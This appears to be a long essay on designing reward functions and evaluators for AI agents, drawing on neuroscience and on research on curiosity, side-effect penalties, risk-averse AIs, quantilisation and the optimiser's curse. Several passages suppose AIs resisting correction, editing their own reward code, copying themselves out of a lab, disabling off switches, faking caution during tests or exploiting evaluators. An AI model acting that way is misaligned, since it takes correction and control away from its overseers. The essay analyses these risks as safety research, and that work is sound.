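Robinson and Berridge explain their result with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). If we leave out later events, a signal's attraction is r + log κ, where r is its learned value and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. In the training state, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the attraction equals r. If r is −2 and salt deprivation raises κ to 20, the attraction becomes about −2 + 3 = 1.

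The same increase applied to every signal would have made the sugar lever and the third lever more attractive too, so κ has to depend on what the signal predicts. Robinson and Berridge say that the rat therefore needs a memory linking the lever to a salty taste, separate from any memory of how pleasant it was. Byrnes's account agrees with theirs on this but differs on what turns the memory into a score. Berridge and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan describe the process as "model-based", a term that usually refers to planning with a learned model. Byrnes objects that this lumps an innate rule together with the cortex's learned predictions, which he considers about as different as two brain mechanisms can be. The distinction matters to someone designing an evaluator because a programmer can write an innate rule directly.

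Another explanation is *homeostatic reinforcement learning*. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) gives an otherwise standard learning agent a drive function that tracks how far the body is from its ideal state. This explains why the same taste can be good one day and bad another. To explain why the rats approached the lever before tasting anything, the model would also need a forecast that salt was coming.

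Byrnes also raises a less interesting explanation. The rats' value function could have generalised from experience if they had at times been slightly short of salt while growing up and had eaten slightly salty food. He thinks this is less likely but worth testing. Something similar happened when another team used a weaker sugar solution. Thirsty rats favoured the lever without any special experience, perhaps because the drink tasted enough like ordinary water.

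### Generalising before the reward

The salt rule needs only a taste and a measure of sodium, but an innate spider detector isn't enough by itself because it misses any spider that is out of sight. Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) distinguishes two places where an agent can generalise from spiders it sees to those it only suspects are there.

If only the value function generalises, the protection doesn't last. At first, the thought of a hidden spider seems bad because it closely resembles the sight of one. But the reward function penalises the animal only while the spider is visible. Each time the animal closes its eyes, the penalty stops, and the value function learns that a spider out of sight is harmless.

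The alternative is to generalise before the reward is issued. A predictor learns which cortical activity tends to accompany the spider detector's signal, and its forecast can trigger the same innate reaction as the detector. An animal that knows a spider is behind the sofa then gets a real penalty even if it closes its eyes, and the value function keeps learning that the situation is bad.

| Situation | Penalty from the detector alone | Penalty with a predictor |
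|---|---|---|
| Spider in view | −1 | −1 |
| Same spider, eyes closed | 0 | −0.8 |
| Someone mentions a spider behind the sofa | 0 | −0.6 |

But the same process could also undo the predictor's learning. While the spider is behind the sofa, the detector's signal is 0. If that signal kept correcting the predictor, the learning rule above would cut a forecast of 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.2, then 0.1. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes that the learning rate drops to zero unless the animal is attending to what it sees. The predictor still produces forecasts during memories, daydreams and conversations, but its weights don't change.

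Attention also has to pick out what the predictor learns from. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. If the predictor updated on that thought, the person might learn to fear Taylor Swift. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem first forces attention onto the spider, which drives out the daydream, and the predictor updates only after that. A critic objected in the comments on *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the person should also become afraid of the dark corner, whoever was standing nearby and the fabric of their own clothes. Byrnes answered that attention shifts around ten times a second, so few of those things are in mind when the predictor updates. That could be right, but it makes the theory depend on timing that nobody has measured for these predictors.

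Pausing updates also has drawbacks. A predictor that never updates while the spider is out of sight can't learn that the basement is safe, however often the person sits upstairs thinking about the basement and nothing happens. Developers face the same choice about whether to pause updates to an AI's value function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that constant updating fits an agent's desires ever more closely to its reward function, including its loopholes. If developers pause the updates, the agent may keep a good desire that the reward function would have eroded. But the result then depends on the order of the agent's experiences, and nothing corrects its concepts when it considers options unlike any it has encountered. Byrnes offers no solution, though he thinks human compassion relies on a similar pause.

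### What neuroscience supports

Reasonably good evidence supports the broad division into learning and steering. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2023 atlas of the mouse brain, in which a disproportionate share of the distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions held many special-purpose rules and the cortex mostly held a general learning method. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant or control mating.

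Evidence also suggests that a single brain can use several teaching signals. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song the bird has memorised from a tutor, so the reward depends on something the bird has learned. These findings fit Byrnes's theory, but other theories could also explain them, because neither finding shows a fixed circuit in a mammal switching between deferring to a predictor and overriding it.

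The evidence on salt supports the rule better than it supports the predictor. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that salt normally pushed the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level, but after sodium depletion it caused larger peaks than sugar had. The rats were tasting the salt, so they didn't need to predict it. Robinson and Berridge studied the response to the lever itself in a separate group of 21 rats by measuring Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active neurons. The lever and salt deprivation together raised Fos by as much as 1,700% in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Deprivation alone had smaller effects in fewer regions. These results show where some of the activity occurred, but not which neurons predicted the salt and which scored it.

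The steering rules aren't completely fixed, either. Greenwood, Greenwood and colleagues (2014), in *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline*, found that one day of drinking salty water changed rats' later preference for salt. Byrnes expects the genes to specify some adjustments of this kind, such as erring towards more salt after repeated shortages. He distinguishes these adjustments from the open-ended learning in the cortex, though he accepts that the distinction isn't sharp.

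Most of the detail is conjecture. Byrnes guesses that the predictors are small clusters of neurons in the amygdala, the lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens, and he says he doesn't know how the brain would set their learning rates to zero. Some of his earlier guesses about anatomy have changed. He is confident about the two subsystems and the predictors, fairly confident about the role of attention, and much less confident about particular social instincts. He still calls the May 2026 version of his preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a sketch. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he asks for brain-wiring maps and other experimental data to ground what he calls "armchair hypothesizing". Asterisk judges the theory "far from validated in its details" and says testing it would probably take several large brain-mapping projects.

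The two-part brain also resembles the discredited "triune brain", in which a rational new brain sits on top of an emotional one and a reptilian one. Byrnes agrees the triune theory is wrong, but his division doesn't depend on one part being newer. The earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems, and in fruit flies, smell signals go both to a centre that learns and to one that produces innate responses.

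The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection to Byrnes's 2020 article, which described the genome as successfully installing a goal in the rat. Yudkowsky argued that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced rats with no concept of it, only complicated machinery that includes an appetite for salt. Byrnes replied that he was comparing programmers to the genes, which build the steering circuits, rather than AI training to evolution. Both points seem sound. The salt rule suggests that someone who knows exactly which signal matters can wire it into a learning agent, but it gives no reason to think that an aim as abstract as reproductive success or human welfare could be wired in the same way.

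### Correction after the act

For most plans that take longer than a few seconds, the innate rules use the value function's output as the plan's score. In unfamiliar situations, that score may be high for something the reward function would penalise, or low for something it would reward. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

Byrnes's clearest example, in *Reward Function Design*, is a person who refuses to try a highly addictive drug. If the person took it, the brain's reward function would give it a very high score. But they have learned what addiction does to people, so their value function gives the plan a low score. The reward function would correct the value function only after a first dose, which the person never takes. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for this reason, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he calls the strategy "deliberate incomplete exploration".

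Some people go further and alter the reward. Someone with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects. In both cases, the person arranges for the reward function to score drinking or drug use poorly, as their value function already does.

These decisions are good for the person, but they look worse to whoever wrote the reward function, because the agent has acted to keep a desire that the function would have changed. An AI with a goal its developers didn't intend could avoid the experiences that would correct that goal, edit its own reward code, or copy itself to a computer outside the lab. The developers could attach an enormous penalty to escaping, but it would arrive only after the copy was out.

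Byrnes expects most capable agents to resist changes to their desires because of instrumental convergence, but he doesn't think this is inevitable. People often welcome changes in their desires over the decades and describe themselves as older and wiser, so an agent could in principle want to be corrected. Developers would still have to give it that desire before it had a chance to escape.

Developers could stage fake opportunities to escape during training, so that the agent is penalised before it can really escape. But just as an agent penalised for lying may learn only to avoid getting caught, this one might learn only not to escape during tests. The salt experiment suggests another remedy, letting a fixed rule score the agent's forecast before it acts. But the rats could forecast salt because they had tasted it at least 50 times, and an agent that has never escaped has no examples of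 escape from which its predictors could learn.

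## Scores that ignore what a plan is about

Some evaluators measure a formal property of a plan or its results, such as how surprising the results are or how much they change what the agent could do next. These evaluators don't detect any concept, so they need no examples of escape. Code can calculate such a property for a plan to bake bread or rob a bank without anyone having to find "bread" or "robbery" among the agent's latent variables.

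### Rewarding surprise

Curiosity, which LeCun included among his agent's drives, rewards an agent for reaching situations that its world model predicts badly. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used the squared prediction error:

curiosity reward = ‖f(x, *a*) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is what the agent sees, *a* is its action and x′ is what it sees next. The encoder φ turns x′ into a list of numbers, and f is the world model's forecast of that list. If the forecast is (2, 5) and the encoding is (2, 3), the reward is 0 + 4 = 4.

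The team trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no reward for game points and no signal when a game ended. The agents scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games when their encoder was trained to work out which action the agent had just taken, and in 70% when the encoder's random weights never changed.

In Breakout, a player scores by knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball. Each missing brick makes the pattern less familiar, so a curious agent keeps hitting them. Losing the game brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict, so it also learns to stay alive. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity matches the score in many games because game designers are good at leading players from one new thing to the next. In games where surprise was only weakly related to points, the curious agent could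 do worse than one that acted at random.

The formula fails when something is unpredictable but the agent can learn nothing from it. Suppose a new part of a maze gives rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 on successive visits as the world model learns it, while a television showing random static gives 5 every time. The television gives the larger reward from the second visit on, and *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) explains that the agent can maximise its reward by watching static forever. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated maze by giving the agent control of a television.

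An early remedy was to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. In the example, the agent would then get 4, 2 and 1 for the maze and nothing for the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested two of Schmidhuber's rules from that year in a grid of 900 cells, half of them predictable and half showing 200 new random bits at every visit. Even a perfect model would have an error of about 7.07 on the random half. After 35,000 steps, the world model's average error on the predictable half was 7.1 under one rule and 2.9 under the other.

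*BAMDP Shaping* describes another repair, which uses the prediction error as Φ in the safe form of bonus, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Suppose Φ is 5 in front of the television and 1 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. The bonus is 3.95 for turning to the television, −0.05 for each further step of watching, and −4.01 for turning away, so the agent can no longer gain by staying there.

Novelty is harder to define for language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, points out that a model can raise some novelty scores by writing incoherently. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for answers to which it assigned low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary task reward, so an answer that earns no reward for being right gets no bonus. The cap depends on a separate test of whether the answer is right, because the curiosity formula would give the same reward for a new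 medicine and an equally surprising explosion.

### Penalising changes in what the agent could do

A designer can easily reward a robot for making widgets, but can't list everything it shouldn't break along the way. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty that doesn't need such a list. The designer gives the agent a set of arbitrary extra goals, which can be random. The agent learns how much reward it could collect for each goal if it pursued that goal from now on, and it loses points for actions that change these attainable values:

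penalty(s, *a*) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, *a*) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

new reward = R(s, *a*) − λ × penalty(s, *a*) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, *a*) is the attainable value of goal *i* after action *a* in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. R is the reward for the robot's real task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a factory robot has three arbitrary goals.

| Action | Attainable values | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4, 2, 6 | 0 |
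| Use up some paint | 4, 2, 5 | 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Take control of the whole factory | 9, 7, 12 | 5 + 5 + 6 = 16 |

The attainable values when the robot is idle add up to 12. If λ is 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 1/12 ≈ 0.06 points for using the paint and 0.67 × 16/12 ≈ 0.89 for taking control. If each action earns 1 point for making widgets, the totals are 0.94 and 0.11, so the robot uses the paint. But if taking control earned 2 points, its total would be 1.11 and the robot would choose it instead.

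The takeover incurs a penalty even though it makes the robot better at all three goals. Turner and colleagues penalise gains because an agent that avoids being switched off keeps its ability to pursue almost any goal. If they penalised only losses, the agent could disable its off switch and incur no penalty.

The experiments used five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, undoing its own good work to cancel a penalty, and interfering with something already under way. An agent that planned with a perfect world model and the full method passed all five tests, while an ordinary learning agent passed only the last two. Five random goals were enough to get the benefit, which suggests that the values attainable for different goals tend to rise and fall together. A broken machine, for instance, gets in the way of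 many goals.

An agent that learned without a world model failed the off-switch test because the damage came too late. In that test, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Suppose one of its goals gives a point for every step it stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. Doing nothing now and disabling it on the next step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would shut down if it kept doing nothing. The planning agent avoided this error by predicting the effects of doing nothing for several steps.

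Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried a harder environment in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers measure side effects by how much it disturbs green cells, which its reward ignores. They used just one extra goal. A small network learned from random play to compress each view of the game into a single number, and the goal was to make that number large, without anyone having to know what it stood for. They compared the results with those of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained without a penalty.

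| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These were good results for a penalty that contained no information about green cells, but they varied. In another set of runs on the first task, agents trained with the same settings still caused just over half as many side effects as PPO. A simpler penalty for any change from the starting position protected green cells better in some of the static tasks, but agents got less reward. When new cells appeared at random, agents trained with that simpler penalty usually got no reward. Raising λ too far had a similar effect on the main method, and the agent stopped moving.

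*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaced the attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusted λ while the agent ran. This provides a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but someone still has to define which outcomes are undesirable.

The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's options, which is often a poor guide to how much the action matters to people. A chatbot that tells a patient a comforting lie may change almost none of its attainable values, while an agent that cures a disease could change many of them and so receive a large penalty.

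### Rewarding the form of reasoning

Developers of reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, use scores based only on form for a more modest purpose. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) learned much of its reasoning from rewards for correct answers to problems that a program could check. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its working between a pair of markers. A simple text search can check for the markers, but it would also accept nonsense between them.

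An earlier version of the model often mixed languages in its working. DeepSeek responded with a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the working

If 180 of 200 words are in English and the question was in English, the written reasoning scores 0.9. In DeepSeek's test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent throughout training. Mathematics results stayed about the same and coding results fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the reward made the reasoning easier to read. But the score doesn't measure whether the English words describe how the model reached its answer.

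Other developers score the length of a model's reasoning, because longer answers take more computation. Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 (2025) compares several attempts at the same question. The shortest attempt gets 0.5, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall on a straight line between them. Correct attempts of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 words would get 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong attempt can't get more than 0, so the model gains nothing by giving up early. Moonshot found that the penalty could slow early learning, so it phased the penalty in.

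These rules work well alongside a test of whether the answer is correct. A model trained only on form could score perfectly with short, tidy English that was wrong.

### Discouraging gambles

Forethought, a research organisation, suggests shaping how much an AI is willing to gamble. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AIs to value each additional dollar less than the one before, following a curve that flattens out:

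u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, and α sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Utility never exceeds 1. If α is 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 about 0.98.

Suppose an AI secretly wants to make paperclips. It thinks that if it rebels, it has a 50% chance of winning the whole universe and will otherwise get nothing. People offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will keep their promise.

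| Choice | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Rebel | 0.50 × 1 = 0.5000 |
| Cooperate for $394 | 0.51 × 0.9806 ≈ 0.5001 |

The AI narrowly prefers to cooperate. An AI that valued every dollar equally would accept the same odds only in return for about 98% of the universe. Forethought calculates that a wage of about 10 cents a day would be worth $394 to the AI if it discounts future money at 10% a year.

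The calculation would be the same if the AI wanted staples instead of paperclips. Forethought therefore wants AIs to be risk-averse "whatever their terminal values turn out to be", meaning whatever they want for its own sake. Supporters argue that this avoids the pointers problem, since nobody has to locate the concept of human welfare, or even of paperclips, inside the AI.

One supporter has suggested applying the formula to an agent's existing reward function. Suppose one plan is certain to earn 200 points and another has a 10% chance of earning 10,000. The gamble earns 1,000 points on average, so an ordinary agent takes it. After the transformation, the safe plan scores 0.86 and the gamble averages 0.10, so the agent chooses the safe plan. But more points always produce a higher score, so the formula can't change the order of two certain outcomes. The invented driving function that gave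 50 points to a long trip ending in a crash and 0 to a parked car would now give them 0.39 and 0, still ranking the crash higher.

According to a note in *Risk Averse AIs*, the online discussion of the report, Forethought's own proposal aims to make AIs cautious about real resources rather than the score used in training. One of its methods leaves the reward function unchanged and pays the AI real money during training, with payments set so that each point of reward adds the same amount of utility. If that amount is 0.1, the first point pays $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. An AI that learns to maximise its expected reward also learns to value money according to the utility curve. This works only if an episode can end with more than two different total rewards, because otherwise the AI maximises its chance of the higher one. Forethought observes that length penalties and format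 rewards usually provide the additional totals.

An AI can also be too cautious. Suppose it could steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α at 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09 and cooperating 0.50, so the AI would cooperate. With α at 1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating 0.51, so it would steal. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) measures how often a model makes each kind of choice, using questions whose options stand for cooperating, rebelling and stealing.

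### Objections to risk aversion

Developers can safely train an AI only on small gambles, so its caution has to carry over to a chance of taking over the world. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* examined whether caution carries over to higher stakes in Qwen3-8B, a small language model. Forethought reports that caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. This is encouraging, but choosing between gambles described in a question is very different from having a real opportunity to take over. An AI that recognised the training might also only pretend to be cautious.

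Even a perfectly trained AI would rebel if it thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay it. Elliott Thornley, who co-wrote the proposal, calculates in *Risk Averse AIs* that an AI with a secure salary worth $800 would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. An extremely powerful AI might be that confident. To address this, Forethought suggests paying earlier, weaker AIs to help make later ones safe.

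Byrnes doubts that payment would produce good work of that kind. If people pay for a safety plan only when they like it, an AI that wants the money has reason to write a plan that pleases them, whether or not it would work. Thornley replied that developers could pay the AI a salary for following instructions, whether or not they adopted its plan, and add a bonus once they could judge the plan. This removes much of the incentive to flatter, but people still have to recognise good work eventually, and the AI has to expect that they will.

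Another worry is that a cautious AI would give in to threats. The researcher Wei Dai imagined a foreign power threatening to destroy an AI's data centres unless the AI helped it. Thornley thinks developers would usually have the advantage, because they can watch the AI more closely, they have a record of keeping their promises, and the threat might be a test. That seems plausible if a stranger is bluffing, but less so if an enemy has broken into the developer's systems.

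Forethought itself identifies the most serious exception to "whatever their terminal values". The curve flattens for gains but falls ever more steeply for losses. At α = 0.01, a loss of 2,000 units has a utility of 1 − e^20, or about −485 million, while no gain has a utility above 1. A one-in-100-million chance of that loss lowers expected utility by about 4.85, more than any gain could make up for. Forethought warns that an AI that cared only about human welfare and measured it on this curve might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of an even worse future. Forethought advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with unconstrained welfare maximisation.

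### Choosing between harmless plans

Formal scores can still be useful alongside a score for the goal. If that score is wrong, a penalty can limit the damage, and so can quantilisation, which picks at random from the better plans. A curiosity bonus can give the planner more plans to compare. But these methods don't help much once the planner has several safe plans to choose from.

Suppose a town asks an agent how to spend $50,000. The town could keep a clinic open in the evenings or put up more advertising for its car park. Both plans have predictable results, leave the agent's own abilities unchanged and involve no gamble, and the agent can explain either in a page of clear English. All the scores in this section would be the same for both plans, so no choice of λ or α could make the agent prefer the clinic. That would require a score that depends on how a plan affects the patients.

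## What search does to a flawed score

Suppose someone writes a rough score for how much each of the town's plans would help patients. The score is right on average but makes mistakes, so each plan's score is its true value plus an error:

score = value + error

For simplicity, this example treats value and error as independent and standard normal, so each averages 0 and falls between −1 and 1 for about two-thirds of plans. A planner that picks one plan at random gets a value of 0 on average. If it draws 100 plans and keeps the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.5, but the plan's value averages only about 1.8. With a million plans, the averages are about 6.9 and 3.4.

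The best of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, and the best of a million averages 4.86. The sum of value and error has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Multiplying the averages by this gives the scores of 3.5 and 6.9. Because value and error vary equally, each makes up half of any high score on average.

In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse. Whoever picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. In the example, the disappointment grows from 1.8 to 3.4 as the search widens, but the chosen plan also gets better, so the wider search is still worth doing. This is true even of a much worse score. If the errors had three times the spread of the values, the top-scoring plan out of a million would score about 15.4 and be worth only 1.5,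 compared with 0.8 for a search of 100.

Smith and Winkler recommend discounting high estimates more when they are less reliable. Halving every score in the first example would remove the disappointment without changing which plan wins. The correction can change the choice when some scores are less reliable than others. If a plan's error has spread e, its expected value is score / (1 + e²). A familiar plan that scores 3 with an error spread of 0.5 is worth 3/1.25 = 2.4, while a strange plan that scores 4 with a spread of 2 is worth 4/5 = 0.8, so the planner should choose the familiar one. But if the designer wrongly believed that the strange plan's spread was also 0.5, that plan would win with a corrected score of 3.2. A wide search will tend to find plans whose error spread the designer has underestimated.

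Another statistical defence is to choose the winner with one set of data and measure its quality with another. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) notes that this separates selection from evaluation but doesn't reveal how large the bias was. It also finds that the bias grows fastest when the competitors are tied and vanishes when one is far ahead. The town could get fresh data if it were able to try out the winning plan on a small scale. Rerunning the same code would not help, because a fixed rule repeats its errors exactly.

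### A rare flaw

Now suppose the code has a bug. It counts appointments, so a plan that books the same patient thousands of times earns a huge score but helps nobody. If one plan in 100,000 does this, a search of 100 plans finds one about once in 1,000 runs. A search of a million plans almost always finds one, and the planner then chooses it.

| Plans searched | Value of the best plan if there were no bug | Chance of meeting the bug | Expected value with the bug |
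|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 10% | 2.5 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 63% | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 99.995% | 0.0 |

The expected value peaks at about 6,500 plans and then falls sharply. If the buggy plan were harmful, with a value of −100 instead of 0, the peak would come much earlier. Searching 1,000 plans would then have a lower expected value (1.3) than searching 100 (1.7).

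The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure standing in for a goal stops tracking it under hard optimisation. In the table, this happens because ordinary plans become rare faster than buggy ones as scores rise. About one ordinary plan in 430 scores above 4, and buggy plans make up less than half a percent of all plans above that level. Only about one ordinary plan in 91,000 scores above 6, where buggy and ordinary plans are roughly equally common. Above 7, buggy plans outnumber ordinary ones by about 27 to 1.

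More search therefore helps as long as most of the plans it adds near the top score highly because they are good. This always holds when errors are normally distributed, because a very large error is then as rare as a very large value, but it fails when huge errors are more common than huge values. A designer can't tell where that happens by reading the code, because it depends on flaws the designer hasn't noticed.

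Testing with a weak planner gives false reassurance. A team that ran 200 tests of 100 plans each would have about an 82% chance of never seeing the bug. If the town then bought a faster computer and searched a million plans, the first run would almost certainly go wrong, even with the same evaluator.

### When looking further ahead makes moves worse

A planner can also use extra computing power to look further ahead. In the chess example, looking one reply further was enough to correct Shannon's formula and save the queen. But around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that for infinitely many possible games, a program with an imperfect evaluator chooses more randomly as it searches deeper, unless it reaches the end of the game. Researchers call this game-tree pathology.

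In an invented game, the player has two legal moves each turn, and every position is either won or lost for the player to move. The evaluator misjudges 10% of positions at every stage of the game. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. Misjudging either of those makes a lost position look won, so a program that looks one move ahead recognises a lost position only if it judges both correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Looking ahead therefore raises its error rate on lost positions from 10% to 19%.

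The error rate on won positions falls to about 7%, since the program has to overlook every winning move. But the next level up swaps the roles of the two players, so the larger error feeds into the won positions. If the wins are scattered at random and make up 62% of positions, the proportion at which the mix stays the same from one level to the next, the overall error rate rises like this:

| Moves searched ahead | Positions misjudged |
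|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 8 | 32% |

The result depends on the assumption that a position's value is unrelated to its neighbours' values. When Nau studied a board game with random, unrelated squares, deeper search made play worse, but the problem disappeared when he made neighbouring positions similar. In chess, a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead after any reasonable move, so several replies give the program evidence about the same advantage. Evaluators also tend to become more accurate late in a game, and a search that reaches checkmate needs no estimate at all. Chess programs therefore play much better when they search deeper.

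Someone writing a score for human welfare can't assume these conditions hold. Two plans for a new hospital may be identical except that one locks the fire exits, so similar plans can differ enormously in value. The evaluator also doesn't become more accurate further ahead, because the world model's predictions usually get worse with distance. Nau's theorem shows that searching further ahead need not eventually make up for a poor score, although it doesn't apply directly to most plans because they don't have an opponent picking the worst outcome.

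### Picking at random from the top

If searching too hard is the problem, the planner could stop short of the maximum score. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a precise way to do this, called quantilisation. The designer supplies a source of ordinary plans, such as a model that imitates what people would suggest. The agent ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

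With q at 1%, every plan in the top hundredth becomes 100 times as likely as before, and the rest drop out. In general, no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was among ordinary plans. It follows that

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

The limit holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought of, because it follows from the probabilities alone. If an ordinary plan caused $50 of damage on average, the quantiliser's plans could cause at most $5,000 on average.

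The appointment bug affects one ordinary plan in 100,000, so at q = 1% the agent chooses a buggy plan about once in 1,000 draws. A planner that took the best of a million plans would choose a buggy one almost every time. The average plan in the top 1% is worth about 1.9, slightly more than the best of 100 random plans. The two methods are closely related because neither can make any plan more than 100 times as likely.

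But the agent gives up the best plans along with the worst. Without the bug, a search of a million plans would have found one worth 3.4. Lowering q to 0.1% raises the average value to 2.4, but the agent then picks a buggy plan once in 100 draws. The loss is far greater for a hard problem. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser at 1% has at best a one-in-ten-million chance of choosing such a plan.

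The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. Over 1,000 separate decisions, the town's agent has about a 63% chance of choosing a buggy plan at least once. If the agent quantilises each step of a five-step plan instead of the whole plan, the factors of 100 multiply, and a harmful sequence could be up to 10 billion times as likely. Designers can avoid this by having the agent choose complete plans, but then it can't adapt halfway through without making another draw.

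Whether quantilisation works depends on the source of ordinary plans. Alex Turner, who led the work on attainable values, asks whether a suitable cut-off exists if the agent draws sequences of actions uniformly at random. Almost all such sequences would be useless twitching, so those that achieve anything impressive could be very strange. Human suggestions are a safer source, but they limit the agent to planning only somewhat better than people. Turner has a similar worry about picking any plan that scores above a fixed threshold, since many high-scoring plans might involve building another, dangerous AI. Quantilisation seems a good choice for the town's budget, where a decent plan is enough and people have plenty of sensible ideas.

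### Wanting diamonds and wanting high ratings

Turner thinks much of the trouble comes from the goal designers give the agent. That goal could be to make diamonds, or to find plans that an evaluator rates as producing diamonds. He argued in 2022 that these goals are very different, and that a capable agent with the second one won't make diamonds.

He illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first both boys do their homework. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously rates anything involving him a little higher, so the boy who wants high ratings starts spending time near the gym. As he becomes far more intelligent, he works out exactly how she judges things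 and discovers that if he scribbled certain symbols on a blackboard and tilted his head at a particular angle, she would rate him 10 million instead of her usual 8 or 9. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a trick.

Turner's argument concerns agents that aim for high ratings. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but isn't aiming for high ratings. The argument also doesn't concern rewards during training, which may or may not make an agent care about ratings. It doesn't require the agent to tamper with a physical device. Even if the evaluator were a mathematical function inside the agent's own planner, the planner would still be searching for inputs that the function scores too highly.

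Turner doesn't think a simpler goal would help. He expects a superintelligent planner to exploit an evaluator for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry just as it would exploit one for human values. He makes an exception for code that gives 1 to a single exact sequence of actions and 0 to everything else. An agent can't exploit such code, but the designer must have already done the planning to write it. For plans that people couldn't have come up with, he is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent agent, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is somewhat more intelligent than the agent.

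Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, accepted that planners exploit evaluators but objected that the alternative has a matching problem, because someone still has to give the boy the right values. The mother might end up with a son who values difficult work for its own sake, enrols in ever harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Developers who reward an AI for making diamonds may accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, or for thinking about "pretty, transparent rocks". An AI that wanted transparent rocks might later fill the universe with quartz. Shah also pointed out that an evaluator only has to be robust enough that its particular agent can't find the errors, and that it can leave questions open. For example, it can favour plans that help people decide whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires.

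Considering only two or three plans, as people usually do, may not make an agent much safer. Shah noted that the safety of those plans depends on the process that generated them. In the town's case, having only three proposals offers little protection if a learned habit has already selected each of them from the equivalent of a million. Wei Dai added that people join cults and adopt crazy ideologies even though they consider few plans at a time, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does.

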